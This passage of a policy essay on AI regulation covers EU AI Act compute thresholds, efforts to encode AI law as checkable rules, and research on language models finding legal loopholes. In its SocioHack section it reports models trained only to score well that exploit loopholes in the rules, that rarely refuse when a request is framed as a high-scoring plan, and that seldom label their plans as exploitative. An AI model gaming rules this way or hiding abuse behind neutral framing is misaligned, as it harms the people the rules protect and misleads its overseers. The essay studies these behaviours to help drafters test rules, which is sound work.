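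The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model, including distillation, as part of the same model. On that view, a small model distilled from a provider's own very large, unreleased model would carry the large one's systemic-risk status. But the annex on compute does not count the teacher's training compute, even when the teacher and student are legally the same model. A regulator could therefore cite the first passage to argue that the student has systemic-risk status, and a provider could cite the second to dispute it. When an unrelated firm does the distilling, only the annex matters, and the student can stay below the 10²⁵ threshold however large its teacher was.

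Run-time computation has become more important since the paper was published. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrated the technique with models that produce many answers and keep the best. They mentioned OpenAI's o1, a model built to use extra run-time computation, only as a sign that the technique might become more relevant. Leading developers have since made it standard for models to reason at length before answering. The paper's estimates for the other techniques are more dated. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, and that many of the models were tiny even by 2024 standards.

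The paper also treats the techniques one at a time, although a developer can use several together. If the savings multiplied in full, a tenfold saving from reuse and a twofold saving from expansion would let a developer use 5 × 10²³ operations to train a model that would otherwise take 10²⁵. The savings probably overlap, because both techniques carry over what an earlier model has learned. Without an experiment that combines the techniques, a legislature can't work out a safe adjustment by multiplying the separate estimates.

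### A model that passes through three firms

Suppose a European laboratory trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes it openly. Three unrelated firms then train it further in turn, each using 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations and publishing the result for the next.

| Who | Compute added | Share of the model it started from | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | – | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
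| Firm A | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Firm B | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 23% | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Firm C | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 19% | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |

This would be unusual today but feasible. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, so each firm would spend around $1.8 million.

Cumulative counting puts the final model above the 10²⁵ threshold, because each firm started from existing weights and the earlier training belongs in the total. The Act therefore presumes that Firm C's version poses systemic risk. If one company had done all four rounds of training, it would have had to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it found.

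It is much less clear that anyone owes those duties here. The laboratory's own model stayed below the threshold, and other firms' modifications aren't part of its lifecycle. None of the three firms used more than a third of the compute of either the model it started from or the laboratory's model, so the result is the same whichever one the Commission means by the "original model". By the one-third guide, none of the firms is a provider, and only providers have a duty to notify.

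The Commission can reasonably answer that one third is only an indication, and that the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that takes a model across the systemic-risk threshold arguably does that by definition. But Firm C could point to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which states more flatly that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document binds a court, and a judge might decide, without using the one-third figure, that Firm C meets the Act's own definition of a provider.

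If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the model it started from, and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². Firm C's contribution is more than 50 times that. Oddly, Firm C would become a provider if the laboratory and the other firms had kept their compute figures secret, but it doesn't because they disclosed them.

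The 30% margin for error could also let Firm C report a total of 9 × 10²⁴, because the true figure of 1.14 × 10²⁵ is less than 30% higher. A firm must give its honest best estimate, so it can't simply choose the lowest number. But a model slightly above the threshold may still appear to be below it, especially when the estimate includes other people's training runs.

The fallback is designation by the Commission, which doesn't depend on compute and so could also reach a model that stayed just below 10²⁵. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But somebody has to notice the model first, and nobody in this chain thinks they have to tell the Commission anything. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. By then, Firm C's weights may have been public for months, and the Commission can't recall copies that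 people have already downloaded.

The Commission must also address a designation to a provider, so it would have to decide that Firm C had become one. Cumulative counting left that same question open. Cumulative counting identifies the model, and designation can eventually attach a firm to it, but neither reliably imposes a duty on anyone before release.

The Commission could fix this by adding to its guidelines that a firm becomes the provider when its modification takes a model's total training compute past 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting fine-tuning above 15%, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose, wouldn't fix it. Their rule determines how much compute to attribute to a model, not who its provider is, and the EU already counts all of the compute here.

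With that sentence added, a student who fine-tuned a model standing at 9.99 × 10²⁴ operations for a week might become responsible for evaluating one of the most powerful open models in Europe. The invented statute discussed earlier had the same problem with its Welsh-speaking hobbyist. A minimum contribution would help, but its level matters. A minimum of $5 million, like the one in New York's first rule on distilled models, would exempt all three firms, since each spent less than $2 million. A minimum of 10²³ operations, which would cost about $100,000 at the same rate, would cover Firm C but not the student.

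### Capability tests, developer thresholds and lineage

In his 2024 message vetoing California's SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom questioned whether the law should depend on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. The most direct replacement for cost and compute thresholds would be a test of what a model can do. Such a test would treat a distilled model and its teacher alike if they performed equally well, regardless of how many firms had worked on either.

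However, a capability threshold has to be set at some level, which can be relative or fixed. The AI Act's level depends on the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission expects it to rise. An older model can then drop out of the systemic-risk category while remaining just as dangerous. An early draft of SB 1047 used a fixed standard, the expected performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A fixed standard keeps old models covered, but more small developers would reach it as training methods improve.

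Capability tests also have to wait until a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training. The tests also cost money, and small laboratories would have to run them just to learn whether the law applied to them. The Commission noted in 2025 that the field of outside evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent. A test at release would miss abilities that appear later, when somebody fine-tunes the model or lets it use more computation to answer.

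A threshold on the developer's revenue is the easiest to administer, because regulators can check it against company accounts. A $500 million threshold also exempts universities, hobbyists and most start-ups. But it can miss models built from other models, because while training a frontier model from scratch takes a rich company, improving one may not. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a team of six built Orca, a small model that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. None of the three firms in the example would need revenue anywhere near $500 million. The threshold would also miss a new company with a lot of investment but few customers, because it uses the previous year's revenue.

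New York's original test, $100 million of spending on frontier training, would have caught that company. It would still have missed the three firms.

Lineage counting, which adds up the training compute of a model and its ancestors, is the best way to handle a chain of modifications. The EU already does this when a model is built from another model's weights. SB 1047 would have done it only in part, because its fine-tuning rule applied only when the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations, so a chain that began below that level would never have counted.

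Lineage counting is hardest to apply to distillation. Weights are fairly easy to trace, because a firm knows which model it downloaded. But a firm that trains on text from the internet may not know how much of it came from another AI model, and the Commission excludes public synthetic data partly for this reason. A rule that counted every teacher model would put developers in breach for data whose origin they couldn't check. It would be fairer to count a teacher only when the developer deliberately collected its outputs for training.

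These approaches can be combined. Compute, including inherited compute, could serve as a simple first filter, with the threshold set low enough to account for the compute developers save by reusing models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations that had trained a model above 10²⁴ operations by the end of 2024. That number has certainly grown, but a filter at that level would still leave out nearly everyone who fine-tunes models at home or in a university department. Developers above it would run a standard set of capability tests, and only those whose models did well would have to meet the full safety duties.

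The AI Act could accommodate this without much change, since its legal test is already based on capability and the Commission can add benchmarks through secondary legislation. However, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Even with an updated threshold, Firm C could still say that it isn't a provider.

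## Can AI laws be translated into checkable rules accurately enough?

Programmers can already translate the structure of an AI law into code well enough to find some missing duties, but they have to choose between rival readings of the terms that decide who is exempt. A proof that a law has no gaps therefore holds only for the readings they chose, and only if the code contains no mistakes. Published translations of the EU AI Act into code contain mistakes, some of them easy to miss.

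### Why tax forms are easier

The best recent results come from tax. *Law And Order* had language models turn US tax forms and their instructions into code, then tested the code on accountant-written returns that the models had never seen. GPT-6's first translation got 95% of the returns right, and this rose to 100% after the correction loop described earlier fixed the boxes that disagreed with example returns. When GPT-6 filled in the returns without writing code, it got only 38% right, or 66% with web search.

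The method needs known correct answers to check the code against. Every box on a tax form has one correct value, so the program can trace a mistake to the box where it began. The researchers also chose forms over statutes because forms are written for ordinary taxpayers and need much less interpretation. The AI Act has no comparable set of correct answers. Even in tax, the researchers acknowledge that matching a set of examples doesn't prove the code is right for every return.

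### One exemption, term by term

The Act's research exemption, which Yew and colleagues quote, covers a system or model if someone developed it and put it into service with scientific research and development as the "sole purpose". A first attempt to write this in logic might be:

Exempt(x) ↔ (System(x) ∨ Model(x)) ∧ Developed(x) ∧ InService(x) ∧ ∀p (Purpose(x, p) → Research(p))

Here "↔" means "exactly when", "∨" means "or", "∀p" means "for every p" and "→" means "implies". In words, x is exempt exactly when it is an AI system or model, someone has developed it and put it into service, and every purpose it has is scientific research and development.

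This formula has a bug. If nobody has recorded a purpose for a model, the last condition is automatically true, because there is no purpose that could make it false. A program would then exempt any model whose file lists no purpose. Adding a condition that at least one purpose exists fixes the bug, but without it the program would still run and report no error.

Fixing the logic still leaves the words:

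| Term | What records can show | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI system or model | What software the team built | Whether it has enough autonomy to be an AI system |
| Developed | Who trained it, and when | Whether a later team's fine-tuning is part of its development |
| Put into service | When someone first supplied it for use | Whether this can apply to a model by itself, since the Act defines the term only for systems |
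| Sole | Which purposes the team wrote down | Whether a use that the team allowed but didn't plan is a second purpose |
| Purpose | The grant application and the licence | Whose purpose matters, and at what date |
| Scientific research and development | Who paid for the work and where the results appeared | Where research ends and product development begins |

No row is free of judgement. If each term had just two plausible readings, there would be 64 versions of this one exemption.

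"Substantial modification", which can turn a later firm into the provider, is similar. The Act defines it as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A program could compare a change with the provider's plan, but a person has to judge whether the change affects compliance. The compute threshold is closer to tax law, because once lawyers have settled whose training runs count, a program only has to compare a total with 10²⁵.

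### Two attempts to encode the Act

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, started from the kinds of statement the Act contains. These include obligations, bans and permissions, as well as exceptions, vague terms, and statements about what people believe or when something must happen. Lawniczak worked in higher-order logic, which is expressive enough to define other logics inside it, and used Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

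The simpler parts went well. Lawniczak encoded three of the practices banned by Article 5, and the software proved that an example system was banned. When Lawniczak left out some facts, the software correctly found a counterexample. It also handled duties that arise only after someone breaks another duty, which make standard logics of obligation inconsistent. For example, providers must ensure that their high-risk systems comply, and must correct or withdraw any that they have reason to think don't.

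Duties that belong to a particular party caused the first problems. Lawniczak tried an existing logic of agency but couldn't confirm that it was consistent, because the software found no situation in which all the logic's axioms were true at once. Lawniczak then extended the earlier logic in two ways. The software could confirm one extension only for situations with at most two possible worlds (alternative states of affairs), and the other only for a single world.

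Lawniczak didn't test exceptions, time, beliefs or vague terms. This matters because a search for exemption chains has to track who owes a duty, when it begins and which exception removes it. Other tools handle some of these separately, such as Catala for exceptions and model checkers for sequences of events, but Lawniczak's results suggest that combining them all in one logic will be hard.

Laabs (2026), in *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification*, took a more practical approach and wrote 14 rules that sort AI systems into the Act's risk categories. Each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. Because the facts may be uncertain, each condition gets a score between 0 and 1. A program combines these scores and applies the rule if the result is above 0.5.

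Laabs compared three ways of combining scores on 1,035 descriptions of AI systems, with accuracy ranging from 78.5% to 84.5%. A statute that joins conditions with "and" doesn't specify which formula to use, and the choice can change whether a system is classified as high-risk. For example, software that monitors students during exams scored 0.92 for being used in education, 0.58 for determining access to education and 0.63 for affecting the course of someone's life. Multiplying these scores gives 0.34, so the software isn't classified as high-risk, but taking the lowest score gives 0.58, so it is.

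The accuracy figures deserve little weight. Laabs supplied both the rules and the correct answers, with no independent legal review, so the figures mostly show how often the program's answers matched Laabs's. The program also took scores as input, so someone had already decided the difficult legal question of how far exam software "determines access". Laabs found that missing rules caused more errors than the choice of formula, and the exemptions from Article 5 were among the missing rules.

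### Tools that leave the judgement to the user

Another option is to ask the user. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) presents a web tool that works out a system's risk category from the user's answers to a series of questions. The researchers tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own projects while the researchers watched, and 67 used the tool alone.

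Participants struggled with the definition of an AI system and with the term "safety component", which means something different in EU machinery law. Several answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, although the questions were about its intended use. Of the ten observed participants who answered a follow-up survey, half felt confident using the tool by themselves. Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure how many classifications were correct. Their tool treats the scientific research exemption as one item on a checklist, so a single tick covers all six judgements in the table above.

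Public compliance checkers work in much the same way. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They ran six scenarios through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports. One scenario was a model developed and tested only for scientific research and never placed on the market or put into service.

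The reports for that scenario were more hedged than those for the other five. On average, 73% of their sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 65% across all the scenarios. Three of the eight checkers, including the European Commission's own, produced reports with such a word in every sentence. The reports were also the least specific about what to do next, which is a weak criticism because someone who is exempt may have nothing to do. Tao and colleagues counted words and didn't judge whether the reports were legally correct.

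The scenario also tested an easy version of the exemption, since the model never left the laboratory. None of the six scenarios covered the disputed case, a research model that its developer later publishes. The checkers would probably handle that case badly. Only four of the eight gave reports that identified the user's role, and only two established whether the user had a system or a model. Without those facts, nobody can tell which exemption applies. None of the 12 checked whether a user's answers were consistent with each other.

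Language models can classify AI systems themselves, but they have trouble recognising those that the Act mostly leaves unregulated. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had one model write 339 descriptions of AI systems to fit the four risk categories, and another model sort them. The second model recognised 89% of the banned systems and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. It put the other minimal-risk systems in stricter categories. It was a mid-sized model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But the Act doesn't define minimal risk, so a system belongs there only if no other category applies. A search for overreach would need to identify these minimal-risk systems.

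### Why a silent error is worse than a crash

A silent error occurs when a program runs and gives a plausible answer to the wrong question. Unlike a crash, it doesn't alert the programmer that something is wrong. Wiles describes an experiment in which a January 2024 version of GPT-4 translated four short rules into code. Three of the translations were wrong, but Wiles accepted all three as correct and noticed the mistakes only while preparing the 2026 paper.

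One rule was that people who aren't wearing a tie, or who are blond, must leave the room. GPT-4's code required everyone to leave, including a person with a tie who wasn't blond. The other three test cases were people who did have to leave, so the results looked mostly correct. In another translation, GPT-4 added a comment that a secretary should have no duty because her colleague wasn't a manager, but the code gave her the duty anyway.

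This was a single session with a model that is now very old, so it can't show how often such errors happen today. Newer models are much better at a related task, translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language whose checker can confirm that code is well formed but not that it expresses what the user meant. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a judge model accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review, also by language models, found that only 4 of the 54 rejections were real translation errors.

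Better models should therefore remove most blunders like the one about ties. But even a flawless translator would have to choose a reading of "sole purpose", because the phrase lacks the settled meaning that a mathematical statement usually has. *Confidently Wrong* describes a system that runs encoded rules reliably, but leaves open whether a model can write rules that capture what legislators intended.

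People make silent errors too, and the published encodings of the AI Act contain several. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring by anyone, but Lawniczak and Laabs both encoded the ban as covering only public authorities. That limit was in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and legislators later removed it. Lawniczak prints the final text of the ban, without the limit, about a page before the code. The Act bans live biometric identification in public spaces only for law enforcement, but Laabs's rule omits that condition and so bans it for everyone. Tao and colleagues found the same mistake in one of the public checkers.

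Davvetas and colleagues summarise the high-risk rules in a formula under which a system may be sold if and only if it is in a high-risk category and meets every obligation. Taken literally, the formula would prohibit the sale of any system that is not high-risk, such as a spam filter. They built their dataset from separate flowcharts, so this error did not affect it.

A silent error in a benefits calculator affects real claimants, and some of them will complain. A proof that no gap exists covers every possible sequence of events, and if an error makes the search miss a counterexample, nobody will complain.

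Whether anyone notices a translation error depends on whether it omits a rule or adds one. Suppose a programmer searches for products that reach the public with nobody responsible for them. The social scoring error leaves out a ban, so the search would report a private company's scoring system as a gap. A lawyer would look up the article and find the mistake within minutes. The biometric error adds a ban that doesn't exist, so the search would treat a shop's face-recognition cameras as already forbidden. It would never check whether anyone owes the high-risk duties for them, and a real gap there would stay hidden. In a search for overreach, an invented duty would cause a false alarm and a missing one would hide a real problem.

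A result of "no gap" depends on the duties that the code contains, so a lawyer should compare each of them with the statute before anyone relies on the result. Programmers can also delete a duty from the code and check that the search reports the gap, much as Goutagny and colleagues planted faults to test CUTECat.

### Will court rulings settle the terms?

Heydari and Leowald argue that vague terms gradually become checkable as courts decide cases. They use philosopher John Horty's theory that each ruling ranks the reasons for and against applying a word. Suppose a court decides that a moped counts as a vehicle in Hart's park because its speed is dangerous, even though people ride it for fun. This ruling ranks danger above fun. The next court must treat a fast motor scooter as a vehicle, and must not treat a child's tricycle as one. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed,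 so the court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

Their real example is the US test of whether an activity is "economic in nature", which helps decide whether Congress can regulate it. In 2005 the Supreme Court settled that question for people who grow marijuana for their own medical use, so a programmer could enter the answer for that group as a rule, even though the test itself sounds vague.

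The argument is sound for old law with many cases, but the AI Act's research exemption is new. Reasons for treating a project as research might be that a university ran it, public money paid for it and the team published a paper. Reasons against might be that a company was a partner, the licence allows commercial use and someone later sold a product based on the model. Comparing each reason on one side with each on the other makes nine pairs. The Act has no settled case law to rank them, so every case is still open.

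Rulings will also come slowly. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so disputes about them are unlikely to reach a court before 2028. Exemption chains may produce especially few rulings, because developers claim most exemptions without telling anyone, and nobody can be prosecuted for breaking a duty that doesn't apply to them. For some terms, such as "placing on the market", courts can draw on older EU product law. Commission guidelines also help, but they don't bind courts and can introduce new vague terms. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some software because of its "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, without defining how limited that capacity must be.

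A legal term's meaning can change even after it seems settled. Heydari and Leowald mention a US case about whether a dredge, a machine for digging underwater, was legally a "vessel". An appeals court treated the question as settled because an earlier ruling had held that a similar construction platform wasn't one. The Supreme Court then decided that the dredge was a vessel. Any proof that relied on the earlier ruling would then have become wrong, even though neither the statute nor the code had changed. Legislators can also change a term's meaning, as they did in July 2026 when they narrowed the AI Act's definition of a "safety component".

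Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that code can encode the wrong rule, and they haven't yet tested their design against other legal AI systems. For terms that remain open, they promise only that the program will check whether someone has addressed every required question in the right order, a modest guarantee that the public compliance checkers don't meet.

### What drafters can check now

Some checks need no judgement about vague terms. A program can confirm that every duty specifies who owes it and what event triggers it. It can also check that the law applies each defined term only to the kind of thing its definition covers. Programmers call this type checking, and it would have caught the mismatch over "put into service" in the research exemption.

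A search for missing duties, like the one on the invented statute, is the next easiest. Drafters should have a lawyer check each reported gap, because it may be a mistake in the code, but each check takes little effort.

For disputed terms, drafters can compare several translations. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models each turn ten provisions of EU law, including Article 5 of the AI Act, into a tree of conditions. For each pair of trees, a solver listed the smallest sets of facts on which the two gave different answers. Another model then turned selected disagreements into short factual scenarios that a lawyer could assess.

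The models split evenly on whether Article 5 bans a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators disagree about this too, so the method had found a real ambiguity. Trees with nearly the same structure could give different answers in many cases, so a reviewer can't assume that two translations are equivalent because they look alike.

Agreement between translations is weaker evidence than disagreement. Lawniczak and Laabs made the same mistake about social scoring in separate projects, so comparing their encodings wouldn't have revealed it. Vernie and Grabmair chose provisions that make sense without much reference to other laws, and compared them one at a time. An exemption chain runs through several provisions, so the method would need more work to cover one.

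Drafters can still run a search once for each combination of readings, since a computer can easily check all 64 versions of the research exemption. If the result depended on a term that legislators preferred to leave to the courts, they could publish the result along with that condition. For example, they could report that the search found no gap, provided that publishing a model ends its research exemption.

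## Can AI systems find gaps nobody has listed, and do repairs hold?

Drafters can give a language model the text of a statute without first translating it into code or listing every possible step. The model might then find steps that model checking would miss because the programmer left them out. The leading models of 2025 were bad at finding loopholes, but by late 2026 researchers had shown that a model could recover more than half of the known loopholes in a set of real regulations, and others had used models to find apparently new gaps in German law. Repairs have a worse record, because a new rule that closes one loophole often leaves a slightly different version of it open.

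### The case for searching a rule before it passes

In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and regulations to search for gaps. He thought precisely specified rules such as the tax code were the most likely targets, and that ambiguity would protect most other systems in the near term.

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposes a program that would read a draft tax rule alongside all existing tax law and flag any new way of avoiding tax. Checking a new rule is much quicker than searching the law already in force. If a scheme combines two rules, and there are 100,000 existing rules and rulings, a new rule creates 100,000 pairs to check, whereas a search of existing law would have to cover almost five billion.

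One of their examples is a real exemption chain. Congress had exempted certain export companies from tax, and in 1997 it created Roth retirement accounts, whose owners pay no tax on growth or withdrawals. Some business owners had their Roth accounts own export companies. The businesses deducted the commissions they paid to these companies, the companies paid no tax on them, and the money went into the tax-free accounts. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) challenged the arrangement, but an appeals court allowed it because Congress had explicitly enacted both tax breaks. If anyone had compared the two laws in 1997, Congress could have barred the accounts from owning such companies.

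### What the models of 2025 could do

In software, a *zero-day* is a flaw the developer doesn't yet know about. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) applies the term to law. Its main example is a clause in Australia's constitution that has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it turned out that some members, including the deputy prime minister, were dual citizens under other countries' laws. The resulting disruption lasted about 18 months, although no court or legislature had changed the rule.

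To test whether AI models could find such flaws, lawyers planted some in real statutes, spending three to ten hours on each. The models received the original statute and the altered one, and had to explain what would go wrong. One lawyer slightly changed the definitions in a technical law so that they still matched the ordinary meaning of the words but took a range of harmful conduct outside the law's prohibitions. New York's removal of distilled models from its definition of a frontier model worked the same way.

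Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of six models, finding 10% of the flaws, but the margin of error was 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could be close to zero. OpenAI's o3 found 6.7%, and the other four found between 1.9% and 5.2%. The percentages are consistent with a set of only nine puzzles, each attempted 10 or 30 times, which would explain the wide margins.

The lawyers had shortened the statutes to the relevant parts, which made the test easier than real legal work. It was harder in another respect, because each puzzle had only one accepted answer and a model got no credit for finding a different flaw. Sadler and Sherburn expected human lawyers to do much better, but they report no human scores. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026, according to Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*. The original scores are for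 models from the first half of 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

Blair-Stanek and his colleagues tested their own idea in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, using 36 tax schemes that people had tried. The schemes averaged 4.3 steps. For each one, they also wrote a broken version, changing a single step so that the scheme could not work and a tax lawyer would reject it. They asked models whether the broken version was "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could at least make a reasonable legal argument for it.

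| Model | Broken schemes it called viable |
|---|---|
| o3 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 (a weaker model, for comparison) | 31 of 36 |

The first three models rejected every broken scheme when asked the stricter question of whether it was legally correct. This means little, because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until those models rejected them all.

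A drafter who used these models would get many false alarms. Blair-Stanek and colleagues argued in 2022 that false alarms matter less than missed schemes, because tax lawyers are good at recognising a plan that won't work. But many specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour, and in 2025 models couldn't sort the schemes for them. When models graded complete schemes, their grades agreed only loosely with an expert's. The rank correlations for the three stronger models were between 0.30 and 0.48 (1 would mean the same order).

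Models sometimes did better at inventing schemes than at judging them. Two models from 2024 received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but none of the steps for reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview's scheme earned the expert's top grade in 11 of 36 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in 7.

One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new, since the researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier example. It combined the rules for shared investment funds with a pair of offsetting investments, so that the taxpayer received most of the loss and other investors received most of the gain.

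They later became less confident in it. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes them calling it "probably a loser in court" and saying that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. Yet the top grade was meant for schemes that work legally. Since specialists can change their minds about a scheme, a drafter should treat a model's finding as a question for lawyers rather than a proven gap.

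Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. The researchers also note that courts block most such exploits through interpretation, so many of the new gaps might close as soon as someone tried to use them. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, suggests that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do because machines take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them did.

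Many models were still weak at long chains of reasoning. *OpenExempt* (2026) tested 13 of them on problems generated from US bankruptcy law. Their performance dropped sharply when a problem needed a longer line of reasoning and contained confusing statements. Tracing a chain of exemptions through several provisions of the AI Act, each with its own conditions, is the same kind of problem.

### A model trained only to score well

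A drafter could also give a program a goal and see how the program reaches it. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) did this with simulated lawsuits. Programs acting for each side chose procedural moves, such as requests for documents, and learned sequences of valid moves that raised the other side's costs. But their score partly rewarded raising those costs, so they were learning something close to what Badhe had asked for.

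Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, describe a larger experiment called SocioHack. It contains 72 simulated rule systems, and the model's only instruction in each is to earn a high score. For example, an airline passenger might earn points for saving money and arriving safely. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads the rules, its role and the scoring system, and writes six plans in ordinary language.
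2. A second model works out which actions each plan involves, what would result and how many points it would earn.
3. Training makes the first model more likely to write plans like the ones that scored well.
4. When a plan exploits a loophole successfully, the second model writes a patch to block it and adds the patch to the rules for the next round.

Thirty-two of the systems are historical. Liu and colleagues took real rules with publicly known loopholes, such as rules on insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, and removed the amendments that later closed those loopholes. They then counted how many of the removed amendments matched a loophole in the model's plans.

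They compared training with other methods that used the same number of plans, 60 for each system:

| Method | Later amendments matched | Plans that matched an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the score | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Repeated sampling, without patches or training | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Prompting with the patches, without training | 42.81% | 79.32% |

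The percentages are consistent with ten amendments per system, in which case the trained model would have matched 196 of 320 and plain repeated sampling 172. The model therefore had most of the ability before training. It was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model. Four other open models matched between 46% and 52% after the same training. Liu and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models.

Another AI model decided what counted as a match. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions against human judgements, and it agreed with the people on 93. The people found the task hard themselves. The two who labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83, and a third person settled the rest.

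### The airline plan

In the airline example, the trained model wrote a plan that combined several gaps in the rules. The traveller looks for a connecting flight that costs less than a direct flight to the stopover city, and leaves at the stopover. A checked bag would go on to the final destination, so the traveller takes only hand luggage. Airlines look for passengers who skip flights and can cancel their frequent-flyer miles, so the traveller leaves their frequent-flyer account off the booking. The traveller also compares fuel surcharges between airlines.

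Liu and colleagues found that this one plan matched nine of the ten later amendments. Some of its parts depend on each other. The traveller has to use hand luggage to be able to skip the last flight, but a reviewer who looked at the luggage rule alone would have no reason to object to it.

The nine matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because a plan that mentions many tricks will match many amendments. The example also differs from most of the AI chains discussed earlier, since a single traveller makes every choice and keeps all the savings. When a university publishes a model and an unrelated firm adapts it, nobody is trying to maximise a score for the whole sequence. Drafters could still use the method by awarding points whenever an untested model reaches the public and letting the program choose every party's moves. SocioHack doesn't include such a test.

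### How much of this is memory?

The simplest objection is that these loopholes were already in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues took the historical ones from news reports, online forums and policy documents, which are common sources of such data. In a longer training run on the airline rules, the model reached its best score in the first round, before that training could have had any effect.

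The same objection applies to a result about drug patents. The first patch from that run matched a reform Congress passed in 2003, and the next ones matched limits the Supreme Court set in 2013. Later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Liu and colleagues present this as the model repeating the history of the law and then going beyond it. But people had publicly proposed those later reforms, so the model may have read about them too.

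The other 40 rule systems provide a better test. A language model wrote 20 *synthetic* systems, each with a planted loophole, and people checked them. The model then retold each one as a *fictional* system, in a setting such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, without changing how the rules worked.

| Rule systems | Training on the score | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 61.25% | 53.75% |
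| Synthetic | 51.95% | 44.15% |
| Fictional | 52.10% | 60.60% |

Repeated sampling did better on fictional rules than anywhere else, so the model evidently wasn't just remembering famous cases and can find a gap in rules it has never seen. It may still have recognised the type of gap, because the planted loopholes came from ten familiar types, such as staying just below a threshold or exploiting a vague definition.

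Training lost its advantage on the fictional rules, where repeated sampling beat it by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues report that training on the historical systems helped with the synthetic and fictional ones. The best version of that model beat models trained directly on those systems by more than 15 points. But this comparison uses the best of several saved versions, so a drafter could not count on an improvement that large.

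Recognising familiar types of gap is useful to drafters in itself, because compute thresholds, self-declared categories and vague terms such as "research" appear in AI laws and resemble types on that list. The results suggest that a drafting office could get most of the benefit by asking an existing model for many plans, without training one.

The evidence that AI can find loopholes nobody had listed is weaker. After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues found that 12.8% of the trained model's plans for the historical systems matched no known amendment. Some of these could be new loopholes and others mistakes. An AI model rated how feasible the plans were, but no lawyer checked whether the unmatched ones would work, and the paper leaves out plans that someone could use against live rules.

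A search also depends on how someone words the request. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues bluntly told them to hack a system, but almost never refused when asked for a high-scoring plan, even though the plans exploited loopholes. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, the trained model identified only 37% as exploitative. A model can therefore produce an abusive plan without labelling it as one, so drafters need to judge each plan by its outcome.

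### One hundred rounds of patches

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical systems, adding patches along the way.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Known amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 70% |
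| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 80% |

New loopholes appeared throughout the 100 rounds. Many patches banned the wording or the particular behaviour that had earned points, but left the mechanism intact. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans complied with the new wording but used the same underlying method.

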